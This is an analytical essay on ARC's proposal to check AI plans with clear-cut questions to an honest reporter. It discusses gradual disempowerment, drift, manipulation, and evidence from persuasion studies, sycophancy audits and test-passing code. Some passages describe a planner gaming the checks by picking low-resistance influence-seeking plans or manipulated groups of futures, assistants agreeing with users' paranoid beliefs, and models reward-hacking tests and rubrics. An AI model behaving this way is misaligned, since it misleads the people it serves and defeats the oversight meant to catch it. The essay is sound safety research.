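*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the steps before criticizing them. AI replaces human workers and then takes over economic decisions, until people hardly matter to the economy. AI-made content floods the culture and may exploit human weaknesses. The state comes to rely on an AI bureaucracy that is efficient but gives citizens no real part in governing. Institutions slowly stop serving people, and the change is effectively irreversible.

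The reasoning is that people keep institutions in line partly because institutions need them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people become less able to align institutions with human values as they become less central to running them. For example, a government that relies on taxes on wages has to care whether people work, but it has less reason to care if it can rely on taxes on data centres instead.

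*Who's in Charge?* adds that before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants. People using assistants may win even if their work reflects human values less well, as long as they produce it faster or it is better in other respects. Much of the economy and culture could then drift away from what people value, even while people are nominally doing the work.

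Each of these changes can be legal, voluntary and popular, and can happen without anyone going hungry. A firm that lets an AI set its prices makes more money, and its customers may be pleased too.

Jedlička doubts that this would happen. He objects that Kulveit and co-authors include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas societies also push back. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also react to what they *expect* from AI, much as bank customers who expect a failure can cause one by withdrawing their money. He therefore expects conflict and organised resistance well before people have lost control.

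This is a good objection to a forecast of how society will develop by itself, but it is less reassuring when an AI has selected a plan from many. Resistance reduces the influence a plan can gain, so an AI that ranks plans by influence will tend to favour plans that provoke little resistance.

In online discussions of the paper, one sceptic asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. The second question is hard to answer if people are starving, but the politician would have a much weaker message if everyone were fed.

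One of the paper's authors argued that institutions, not individuals, develop and deploy most AIs, and that institutions serve people much less well than they seem to. Another participant replied that if each AI did what its user wanted, people could ask their AI where a proposed form of government would lead, and it would warn them if the result would be total disempowerment. This reply is stronger if we assume an honest reporter that ordinary citizens can question, but they would still need to ask a question that has a clear answer.

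*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could do better and even give them more effective control over their situation. Refusing to hand decisions over could therefore be a grave mistake. ARC's scheme allows for something similar, since a person may choose a machine as the next delegate. So a check that rejected every plan in which AI makes most decisions would reject some plans that people might have good reasons to want.

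Apart from the checks, the delegation score should penalize a plan that leaves people powerless. This works if the AI counts influence people can actually use. If it counts everything it holds on their behalf, a society that has stopped making decisions could look very powerful.

### Do people still decide?

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 laws a year and an elected parliament passes 998 of them. Whether parliament passed a particular law is clear-cut, but it reveals little about who is in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that humans could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It rates human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but the rating depends on judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

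People could ask what parliament would have done with different drafts. Suppose the AI had submitted the opposite of each law. In one country, parliament would have passed 10 of these, because the AI normally drafts what the members want. In another it would have passed 990, because the members pass whatever they receive. The two parliaments have identical voting records, and an honest answer to the hypothetical question tells them apart. (ARC isn't sure that an AI can answer such questions, as its delegation score also requires.)

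A parliament that would have passed 400 of the opposite laws is harder to classify, because no particular number marks the point where members stop deciding. People could choose a number, as countries choose a voting age, and the check would then be clear-cut. But a planner that gains by taking decisions away from people would have reason to stop just short of the limit, so people should choose a limit they would accept even if the planner came that close to it.

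Even at 990, there may be nothing wrong. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes disempowerment from deference, which isn't inherently a problem. A patient who would have followed her doctor's advice even if it had been the opposite hasn't necessarily lost control of her life. The members of parliament may defer to the AI because it has earned their trust.

It may be better to ask whether people could take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. If most citizens wanted to shut down the AI administration next year, could they do so and still eat? In many cases that question has a clear answer. The worst form of gradual disempowerment therefore does disturb something clear-cut, provided people ask about reversing it before it happens. The verdict is ambiguous for the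 milder forms, where people could take control back with great effort but never try.

### Treating ambiguous as failed

ARC advises rejecting a plan when the case is unclear. Applied strictly, this means a plan passes only if the result of every check is clearly favourable. The rule would stop the milder forms of disempowerment once the answer to "do people still decide?" changed from "yes" to "hard to say". It would also stop attempts to copy people or merge them with machines until people had worked out what they thought about that. It would not prevent Alice's narrow life, where the answers are clear and favourable.

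The rule would also have blocked some ordinary progress. Before mechanical ventilators, doctors could nearly always tell whether someone was alive, which ARC treats as a model of a clear question. Ventilators made some cases unclear, because they can keep a patient's heart going after the brain has permanently stopped. Someone applying the rule around 1950 might have rejected ventilators for that reason, even though they went on to save a great many lives.

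ARC could reply that the rule applies to particular plans. Putting a polio patient on a ventilator until she recovers leaves her clearly alive, so that plan passes. But a plan to supply ventilators to every hospital will almost certainly produce some unclear cases, and people would have to decide how many to accept. They would then be weighing benefits against ambiguity, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

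People who add checks to miss fewer harms will also reject more good plans, and someone less cautious may carry those plans out. Suppose people use 200 checks and each is unclear for 1% of good plans. If the unclear cases are independent, 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, of good plans will be unclear on at least one check and so be rejected. The true figure would be lower if the same few plans were unclear on many checks.

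### When should a reporter answer "ambiguous"?

The rule also needs a reporter that recognises unclear cases, and the guarantee of honesty doesn't provide one. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to ARC's report, prompted a long discussion in its comments about whether training could produce such a reporter. "Ontology identification" here means finding the parts of an AI's model of the world that correspond to human concepts.

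The post supposes that developers train a reporter on an "easy set" of cases that people can label without error. The reporter must never answer yes when the truth is no, though it may wrongly answer no. It must also answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set. Developers can then add the newly solved cases to the easy set and train another reporter. If they can always find a predictor whose internal workings make the next step possible, there is no reason for the process to stop until the reporter answers every case correctly.

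The post treats this conclusion as a sign that something is wrong. People adapt their concepts to unfamiliar situations in ways that depend on what they want. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the right licence. The organisers could have adapted their categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A reporter that makes such choices correctly must have learned a lot about people's values, yet its training data contained only answers to factual questions. The post presents this as an informal argument, not a proof that such a reporter is impossible.

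A commenter replied that a concept needn't cover every case. The reporter could recognise easy cases, solve some hard ones that have a clear answer, and label the rest "ambiguous". A planner could then aim for futures where the diamond is *clearly* safe. Nobody needs to decide which arrangements of molecules count as a person in order to avoid a future where people are burning in a volcano. Another commenter complained that the post began by excluding ambiguous cases but ended by requiring answers to them.

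The reply was that even knowing when to stop requires knowing what people value. Suppose a robot surgeon could turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. All the dog's organs would work, but it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless, and so is mirroring a diamond, so a reporter would need some way to know that mirroring a dog makes "healthy" the wrong word for it. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't think to ask about food, and even an autopsy would show normal organs.

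But the owner could ask whether the dog will be alive in a month. The answer is no, and she can understand that without knowing any chemistry. So the dog is a weak example of a harm that clear-cut questions can't reveal, though it shows how a word can stop applying without anything looking wrong.

A reporter can allow for this by erring toward "ambiguous", since it doesn't have to find the exact edge of a concept if it stays well inside. Losing a useful plan to a needless "ambiguous" is better than giving a wrong "yes" that may kill the dog. The commenter's proposal can still work if the reporter is this cautious, but as a reply elsewhere in the comments pointed out, developers who rule out every very sophisticated plan will struggle to compete with those who are laxer about safety.

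Another commenter suggested making the reporter less confident the further a case is from the labelled examples. This would work well for mirror-image dogs, which are far from ordinary ones, but less well for a slow change if developers kept adding recent cases to the examples, because each new case would be close to the last.

### Small steps

Suppose the share of her decisions that Alice makes without the AI falls by one part in 2,000 every day, which is far too little for her to notice. After a year the share is about 83% of what it was at the start, and after ten years about 16%.

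Suppose people reject any change that takes away at least 1% of Alice's independence. Every day passes if they compare it with the day before, but the check fails if they compare days three weeks apart. The rule about ambiguity doesn't help with the daily comparison, because a tiny difference from yesterday is clearly acceptable.

ARC's chain of delegates is vulnerable to this because each person judges a situation close to their own. The person who judges day 2,000 comes from day 1,999 and already sees most of the changes as normal.

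Christiano and colleagues describe an unintended drift of this kind. Suppose people could live in a slightly different atmosphere with no immediate ill effects, but it gradually affected their thinking. If this happened slowly enough, an outside observer might never see that anything had gone wrong, because by then the effects would be too subtle and too far removed from familiar life. ARC suggests keeping people, where possible, in conditions like those they are adapted to and making changes slowly. It regards this as a general challenge of rapid technological change rather than an alignment problem as such. That division of work is fair, but people who rely on narrow questions for safety still need an answer.

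One answer is to compare across longer periods. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI and measures her disempowerment against her starting point. The measure is what she could originally have achieved on her own minus what she can now expect to achieve, both judged by her original goals. If she could have reached 60 on some scale and can now expect 45, she has lost 15, no matter how many small steps led there.

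A fixed starting point has drawbacks. The paper lists as a limitation that the comparison with the original person goes on forever, although her unaided skills fade with disuse. Using her original goals is also a problem for ARC, which wants people to be free to change their minds. Someone who wanted to be rich at twenty and is glad to be a teacher at forty has achieved little by her old goals.

Comparisons across long periods work better on facts than on values. Today's Alice may not be able to tell whether the Alice of 2046 has good values, but she can ask how many decisions her future self makes without the AI and whether she could stop using it. Someone still has to choose which facts to track. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends looking into methods such as longitudinal studies, which follow the same thing for years, because people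 may not notice a subtle loss of control until after they have ceded authority. It adds that a formal framework must first clearly define gradual disempowerment.

People could also trace the history back to an undisputed start, as ARC does with the strawberry. This works well for exposing sudden interference, since a forged memory or a replaced official would break the chain of ordinary events. But people may also lose influence through ordinary events alone. Suppose a parliament lets an AI check tax returns, then lets it draft budgets, then stops reading the drafts. The history still leads back to elected members who were clearly in charge and approved each step.

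People could ask whether the members at the start would have approved of all the changes taken together. If an honest reporter can predict their reaction, this catches drift that every daily comparison misses. But it also lets the original members veto moral progress. For example, most parliaments of 1800 would have been appalled by a future in which women vote.

### Which ambiguity can people tolerate?

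A commenter on ARC's report thought ARC was assuming that, for every case that matters, there is some judgment people would make if they knew all the facts. He didn't believe in any such state of knowing all the facts, because people can learn the facts in different ways and may reach different judgments depending on how they learn them, even in mildly interesting cases.

The commenter also considered averaging over the different ways of informing people, but thought this would work only some of the time. When people converge on a few sensible answers, an average or the most common answer will do. But sometimes they have views about how to handle the information and would call the plain average biased. When they don't converge at all, the AI should notice that they are judging badly and give their opinion little weight.

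Christiano answered that ARC asks only for an AI that doesn't give unambiguously bad answers. If a person could defensibly agree with the AI after the facts were revealed in some way, its answer is probably good enough. He asked for a concrete case in which people might reach different judgments, yet it would be catastrophic for the AI not to give the "correct" one. He also pointed out that ELK never involves asking how good an outcome is. People can disagree about whether the diamond stayed in the room, but he thought that was fairly different from disagreeing about how good an outcome is. He acknowledged that there were many reasonable objections to ARC's claims about narrow questions and manipulation.

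The commenter took Christiano to be asking for a case where people would sometimes make catastrophic judgments, and he thought such cases exist. If so, agreement from *some* people isn't enough to show that an answer meets a decent standard. Encountering such a case by accident might be tolerable, but he saw reasons to expect optimization pressure to push an AI's plans towards the limits of human judgment.

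Another participant agreed that people's beliefs depend on the path they took to reach them, but said ARC was postponing that problem, not denying it. ELK already fails in cases where the path hardly matters, so researchers can work on those first.

This supports ARC's choice of research problem, but it doesn't show that narrow questions will be enough, because Christiano's standard for an answer is too lenient for accepting a plan. An answer meets his standard if people would defensibly agree with it after *one* way of learning the facts, but to accept a plan safely, people would want it to pass after *every* reasonable way.

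In the parliament example, if people hear that elected members approved every law, they may say that people still decide. If they hear that the members would have passed the opposite laws too, they may say that people don't. Both answers are defensible, so a reporter that answers "yes" when asked whether people still decide hasn't clearly failed. A planner rewarded for "yes" can look for futures where a single flattering description is enough to make that answer defensible.

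People could ask the reporter whether another fair description would change their minds, and reject the plan if it would. Disagreement between descriptions would then count as an ambiguous verdict, so the rule would apply. But the rule would also reject more acceptable plans, since a determined critic can find an unflattering description of nearly anything.

### Inexpressible and indeterminate badness

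An outcome's badness may be inexpressible, meaning that the outcome is definitely bad but in a way that people don't yet have the concepts to describe. Or its badness may be indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about whether the outcome is bad, even for someone who knew everything and had better concepts.

An outcome counts against ARC's view only if it is definitely bad in a way that clear-cut checks can't express. If a plan leads to an outcome that is neither definitely bad nor definitely fine, the checks haven't missed a definite harm by passing it. People may still prefer to avoid that outcome, but they can't say the checks gave them a false sense of safety.

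Outcomes that are bad only in ways people can't describe are also rarer than they may seem, because a harm nobody can describe often has effects that people can describe. For example, people who had no concept of a virus could still count how many people died. The owner of the mirror-image dog can't say what the surgeon did wrong, but she can ask whether her dog will live. A harm gets past the checks only if people can't describe its effects either, or if the effects appear later than anyone asks about.

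Beings with an unclear moral status may meet this condition. Suppose an AI uses billions of some new kind of creature while gathering resources, and people in 2100, who have better concepts, conclude that the creatures had been suffering. The harm was definite, but people in 2030 had no question that captured it. Leaving the hard questions to future people, as ARC proposes, protects the choices they can still make, but it does not help creatures that have already suffered from treatment that today's moral views permitted.

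People in 2030 could ask whether the plan uses anything whose moral status they haven't settled. This question is about their own knowledge, so it may have a clear answer even though the creatures' moral status is unclear. Rejecting such plans would keep the AI from using the creatures. Applied consistently, this rule would also stop people from farming insects, so they would have to change their own habits substantially or make exceptions that a planner could exploit.

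Alice's contented, narrow life is harder to classify. People disagree about whether it is bad, but that doesn't mean the question has no definite answer, because one side may be wrong. We could ask whether she would still choose this life after trying others, but her answer might depend on which life she tried first.

There is reason to think that something has gone wrong, because ARC wants people to have room to grow as well as safety. Alice is safe, but she may never become wiser if nothing in her life requires her to think. Whether she still has room to grow is much less clear-cut than whether she is alive or fed. ARC hopes to judge people's reflection by tracing its history, as with the strawberry. An honest history of Alice's reflection would contain nothing suspicious, because she hasn't changed her mind about anything in years.

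## Can manipulation be screened out because it is rare?

Alice might also change her mind because somebody arranged it. A clever stranger at dinner might talk her into a position that she wouldn't endorse if she saw how he did it. She might catch a virus that causes hardly any symptoms but slowly changes what she values. Christiano and colleagues give both as examples of changes that a person can miss when looking at a prediction of her next day. *Subtle manipulation* is a change to people's later judgments that they couldn't recognize as manipulation, either before or after it happens.

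ARC concedes that narrow questions won't expose manipulation. When people have no explanation of their own for an event, an honest reporter may attribute it to chance, as with Bob's 7. If Alice comes home from dinner with a slightly different opinion, "chance" could refer to the wine, her mood, or what Christiano and colleagues call "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand".

An attacker, or the AI itself, could use causes she treats as noise to change what she will want in twenty years. This matters a great deal if the AI takes its goals from what she will want then.

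The obvious fix is a more ambitious reporter that tells people when something they would disapprove of has influenced a decision. Christiano and colleagues think the methods they study probably couldn't produce such a reporter, but they say researchers may want to concentrate on methods that could if there is no other defence against manipulation. So the case for settling for narrow questions depends partly on whether their other defence works.

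### One advertisement in a thousand

The other defence relies on manipulation being rare by default, because it happens only when someone chooses their actions very carefully. This defence doesn't require anyone to detect manipulation.

Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible picks a ten-second advertisement, and Alice watches it. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She can review her reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. If the AI judges the outcome by what Alice concludes after careful thought, it will rate the outcome as excellent and have no reason to warn her about the advertisement.

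Before she saw the advertisement, though, she could have watched any of many others. She doesn't know how advertisements affect her values, so she doesn't much care which one she sees. Today, she would trust her possible future selves equally, whichever advertisement they had watched. Christiano and colleagues propose to consult all of these selves. Almost all would think a paperclip-filled world pretty bad, and the only one who would disagree happens to be the one who actually exists.

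As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements, one of them manipulative, and the futures they lead to look equally good to Alice beforehand. Each future Alice rates two worlds from 0 to 100. The 999 ordinary Alices give the paperclip world 0 and a prosperous, ordinary world 60. The manipulated Alice gives the paperclip world 100 and the ordinary world 0. If the AI asks only her, the paperclip world scores higher. If it averages all 1,000 ratings, the paperclip world gets 0.1 and the ordinary world 59.94.

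The method doesn't require anyone to know which advertisement is manipulative or how it works. It also works if the marketer is certain to show the manipulative one, because the average includes the advertisements Alice could have seen, regardless of how likely each was. A marketer whose search always finds the one manipulative advertisement therefore gains almost nothing, as long as the average still includes the other 999.

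However, the rating scale must have a maximum. If the manipulated Alice could give the paperclip world a million points, its average would be 1,000 and it would win. Using the median rating instead of the average would prevent this, since the median stays at 0 however high one Alice's rating is. ARC hasn't settled details like these. Christiano and colleagues call the idea their current best guess and expect many complications in formalizing it.

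Averaging also gives little weight to rare influences that are good. Suppose that in one future out of 1,000 Alice reads a book with a new and correct argument that she has been treating animals badly. Her conclusion is as unusual as the one about paperclips, so it gets as little weight. She could reduce this problem by saying in advance that she would rather become someone who has read widely and argued with people she trusts. Those futures would then no longer look equal to the rest, and she could choose among them. But she would have to know beforehand which experiences to favour, and a skilled manipulator would try to make his advertisement look like one of them.

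### When the healthy condition is the rare one

ARC's own example of a slightly altered atmosphere that slowly damages people's thinking shows how averaging can go badly wrong. Suppose the AI considers 1,000 mixtures of gases that all seem fine at first, but people can keep thinking clearly in only ten of them, including ordinary air. Years later, 990 of the 1,000 possible Alices can no longer think clearly. If the AI averages all their opinions, the impaired Alices outweigh the others by 99 to 1.

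An Alice who reaches an unusual conclusion may have been manipulated by an advertisement, or she may be one of the few breathing air that lets her think clearly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't tell these cases apart. They suggest presuming that the average conclusion is right unless there is a good argument against it. One such argument is that Alice's situation closely resembles the conditions people are adapted to, so it is more likely to leave her thinking intact. The AI could use this argument for normal air without knowing why other mixtures of gases do harm. ARC doesn't want the AI to favour whatever would happen by default, because that may include a marketer choosing what Alice watches.

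This answer makes sense for air, because people have always breathed much the same mixture. It is much harder to say how much advertising or conversation with machines people are adapted to. A strict preference for old conditions would also count against schools and printed books.

Christiano and colleagues expect fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, since a change in the air doesn't adapt to people's precautions. But a marketer who knows that the AI trusts whatever resembles ordinary life can adapt by paying one of Alice's friends to recommend paperclips over coffee.

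With this exception, Alice's AI can no longer rely only on how common each conclusion is among her possible selves. Somebody also has to decide which conditions are good for thinking, which is a much less clear-cut question than whether she has eaten.

### What would have happened otherwise

To calculate the average, the AI has to work out what Alice would have concluded after each of the 999 advertisements she never saw. These conclusions are *counterfactuals*, claims about what would have happened otherwise. If the AI is choosing what to show her, it has to consider the alternatives anyway, but Christiano and colleagues expect much more difficulty when someone else is choosing.

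If the marketer lost his television slot, he might buy a billboard, and if he couldn't get one, he might turn to Alice's friends. If the AI considers only futures in which he behaves as he really would, nearly all of them contain some successful manipulation, and the average favours paperclips. To find 999 unmanipulated Alices, the AI has to imagine the marketer choosing advertisements he would never choose.

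ARC responds by widening the set of possible worlds to cover what adversaries could do as well as what the AI could do. The attacker has to reason about these options too, because steering Alice's values over five years requires forecasting how she will react to various advertisements. Christiano and colleagues hope that an equally capable AI can make the same forecasts, and that ELK can then reveal that Alice doesn't value paperclips in most of the equally good-looking worlds.

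But as with the delegation score, Christiano and colleagues aren't sure that people can ask an AI such questions at all, and getting the answers may take an additional step beyond ELK. The guarantee of honesty is little help, because the AI may not unambiguously know anything about what would happen if the marketer acted out of character. They think it "fairly plausible" that this will remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK. They knew of no other approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, so they couldn't say whether existing work on counterfactuals would help.

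The attacker may also be cleverer than Alice's AI. If the AI doesn't know he exists, it can't defend her. ARC thinks the AI will more probably know in general terms that someone is trying to influence her. For example, it might know that a paperclip company has hired a superb marketer, and so expect Alice's opinion of paperclips to rise, without knowing which advertisement will do it. ARC hopes the AI could use the same rough reasoning to estimate what Alice would think if the marketer had left her alone, which it describes as plausible but far from certain.

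### Choosing a whole group of futures

An AI can still influence the judge of a world when the judge is separate from the people living in it. The average is supposed to address this problem, and it does if the AI can only pick one future from a fixed group. Christiano and colleagues don't discuss a planner that can choose between groups.

Suppose Alice can get her news from service A or service B. Today she sees no difference between them, and the answers to all her usual questions about food, health and safety are the same for both. Each service leads to 1,000 possible future Alices. One ends up loving paperclips under A, compared with 700 under B. The ratings are the same as before.

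| Whose ratings the AI averages | Paperclip lovers | Paperclip world | Ordinary world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of A | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1 | 59.94 |
| Users of B | 700 of 1,000 | 70 | 18 |
| Users of A and B | 701 of 2,000 | 35.05 | 38.97 |
| Users of A, B and a third service just like B | 1,401 of 3,000 | 46.7 | 31.98 |

If the AI averages within one service, a planner can raise its best possible score from 59.94 to 70 by putting Alice on service B and making paperclips. The planner doesn't need to look for a manipulated Alice, because most of the group is already manipulated.

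ARC could reply that the two groups looked equally good to today's Alice, so the AI should average over both. In the example, averaging favors the ordinary world only narrowly, and adding one more service like B reverses the result. The planner might not need another service. If it made 3,000 versions of the one manipulative advertisement, with slightly different music, and the AI counted each version separately, about 75% of the possible advertisements would be manipulative.

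There is no obviously correct way to count possible futures. The AI could weight each one by how likely it would be if nobody were trying to influence Alice, which would make the 3,000 versions count for very little. But then it would again have to know what would have happened without that influence.

People could compare the groups. If an honest reporter forecasts that hardly anyone on service A but 70% of the people on service B will come to love paperclips, Alice has good reason to be suspicious of B, even without knowing how B does it. However, a large difference doesn't show which group is thinking more clearly, since people also leave a good school with opinions they wouldn't otherwise have held.

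Manipulation may also become common without a planner. When many companies pay for advertisements that influence Alice, the effects may partly cancel out in the average if the advertisements pull her in different directions. But if all the companies want her to rely more on AI products, for instance, the effects will add up, and the average Alice will rely on AI a great deal.

### Do people notice when an AI changes their minds?

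*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated how far they agreed with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

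Ordinary online workers moved people's ratings by 4.7 points compared with the control group, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and had done about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of the debaters then practised for another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

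The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. This suggests that the AI won mainly by supplying more information, which is very different from a ten-second advertisement that works in some hidden way.

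People were very poor at telling which information was false. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) between the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation and people's feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. An honest reporter would help people identify false claims, because whether such a claim is true is usually the kind of clear-cut question it is meant to answer, but it wouldn't help against true claims selected for their effect.

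The experiment's design lends some support to ARC's idea. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, but the researchers could still measure how far the conversations had moved them by comparing them with a control group. ARC wants to compare possible futures in a similar way. The researchers had a much easier job, though, because they assigned people to groups at random and chose a harmless conversation for the control group. If everyone had talked to a persuasive AI, the researchers would have had no control group.

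The researchers also produced these effects without a brilliant marketer, by telling six widely available models to persuade people with information. If conversations like this become part of daily life, futures in which no AI has tried to change Alice's views may become rare. How much that matters depends on whether the effects last and whether they push views in the same direction.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments to rate their positions again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 did. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had preregistered the original experiments but not this follow-up.

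In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. When people got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

One conversation, then, usually has a small effect or none that the researchers could detect. They didn't test what happens when someone talks to the same AI every day for years. They also measured opinions about particular policies and very small gifts, which can change while a person's values stay the same. For example, someone who learns that a policy costs twice as much as she thought may turn against it even though she still cares about the same things.

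### What users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* looks for harmful influence in ordinary use. Its researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, and for users who handed over to the AI their value judgments or decisions that ought to express their own values. Over 95% of the classifications they compared with human ones were within one step on a four-step severity scale.

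Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

When conversations put people at risk of false beliefs, the AI most often agreed too eagerly with what they already suspected. In some severe cases, it agreed that relatives or government agencies were following them, and the users took each reply as proof and added to the story. Nobody had searched for the reply that would make a user feel persecuted. ARC expects manipulation to be rare because it takes careful selection, but that reasoning doesn't apply to this kind of distortion or to a gradual loss of influence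 that nobody planned.

The researchers also took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average, for all three kinds of risk. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where users seemed to have judged or acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then telling the AI "it wasn't me". But the researchers often recognised these cases by the user's regret, which makes the low approval less reassuring.

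These ratings don't show that people prefer to be misled, because each one applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. But if users had generally noticed the problem and disliked it, the ratings would probably be lower.

*Who's in Charge?* also tests whether a model trained to predict which replies people prefer would filter out the risky ones. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over someone's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and let the preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the selected reply was risky.

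The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone across conversations, let alone over five years. In the 1.5 million conversations, they found no one who had clearly ended up with value judgments that weren't their own. But they could recognise such a person only if she said so before the conversation ended. They would have missed an Alice who had come to love paperclips and was happy about it, because she would have had no reason to complain.

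## What systems trained on explicit checks have shown

Nobody has yet run a powerful planner against an honest reporter, but developers routinely test AI systems on lists of explicit checks, and some now train on them. Researchers can therefore compare how often a system passes the checks with how good its work is overall. A gap that grows during training is some evidence for the objection from optimization, though it can also come from mistaken graders or missing questions rather than from badness that no clear-cut question captures.

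### Code that passes its tests

Software has unusually clear-cut checks, because an automatic test runs the code and returns pass or fail. The people who maintain a shared project look at much more than the tests when they decide whether to accept, or "merge", a proposed change.

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, compared automated tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests, and its solutions passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers read 15 of the solutions and found that none was fit to merge as it stood.

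Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so most of the rejections are unsurprising. Of the four, one got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had problems such as bad formatting, and two had other quality problems. METR guessed that a person would need about 26 minutes to make each one mergeable. Four solutions are far too few to support a percentage, but they show the kinds of problems the tests missed.

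METR (2026) repeated the comparison with more data and better judges. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems. The maintainers did not know who or what had written the changes. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged about 24 points lower than their test scores. Some rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

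This gap is less damning than it sounds. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human developers usually get. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old. OpenAI points out that tests may also reject correct solutions, because programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change. But when METR's maintainers looked at a small sample of changes that had failed, they found valid work for only one of 27 problems.

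People could have checked for nearly everything the tests missed by asking clear-cut questions. In 2025, METR scored each of its five kinds of fault as present or absent, and "is the new function documented?" is about as clear-cut as "does it return an empty string?" These studies therefore show that the checks were incomplete, not that outcomes can be bad in ways that no clear-cut question would reveal.

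They also provide little evidence about optimization pressure. Nobody had trained the 2025 agent on these tests, so the gap appeared without any search for code that would pass them but that maintainers would reject. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, which might mean that the gap widens as models improve. But METR calls this weak evidence, and with only the leading models included, the difference shrinks to about four points a year, too small to distinguish from zero.

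### Rewarding a model for meeting criteria

No automatic test can confirm that medical advice is good. For tasks like this, developers give each prompt a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria such as "advises the user to see a doctor", and have a second model judge whether an answer meets each one. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

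Here sₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is that criterion's weight. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Over hundreds of steps, this amounts to a search for answers that meet the criteria, which is closer to ARC's planner than a one-off test is.

Training on explicit checks can improve a model. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) generated lists of yes-or-no requirements for 130,000 user instructions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The model improved on all five benchmarks, including two that measure general helpfulness. But in early runs it had sometimes written an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a requirement to every list that the response address the request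 directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans, using criteria that another model had extracted from published papers. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing its plans with those of the untrained model, and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals. Because the judges were people, this is the best evidence here that overall quality can rise along with a score on explicit criteria. The researchers had noticed plans growing longer in early experiments, so they penalised any plan over a strict length limit. They also marked a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines. One of these was to have no overlooked flaws, so the grading involved much more than checking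 a list of mundane facts.

Longer training can reverse the gains. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that when developers optimize outputs to score well on a learned model of human preferences, their quality, as judged by a more trusted model, rises and then falls. Researchers have since found the same pattern with rubrics.

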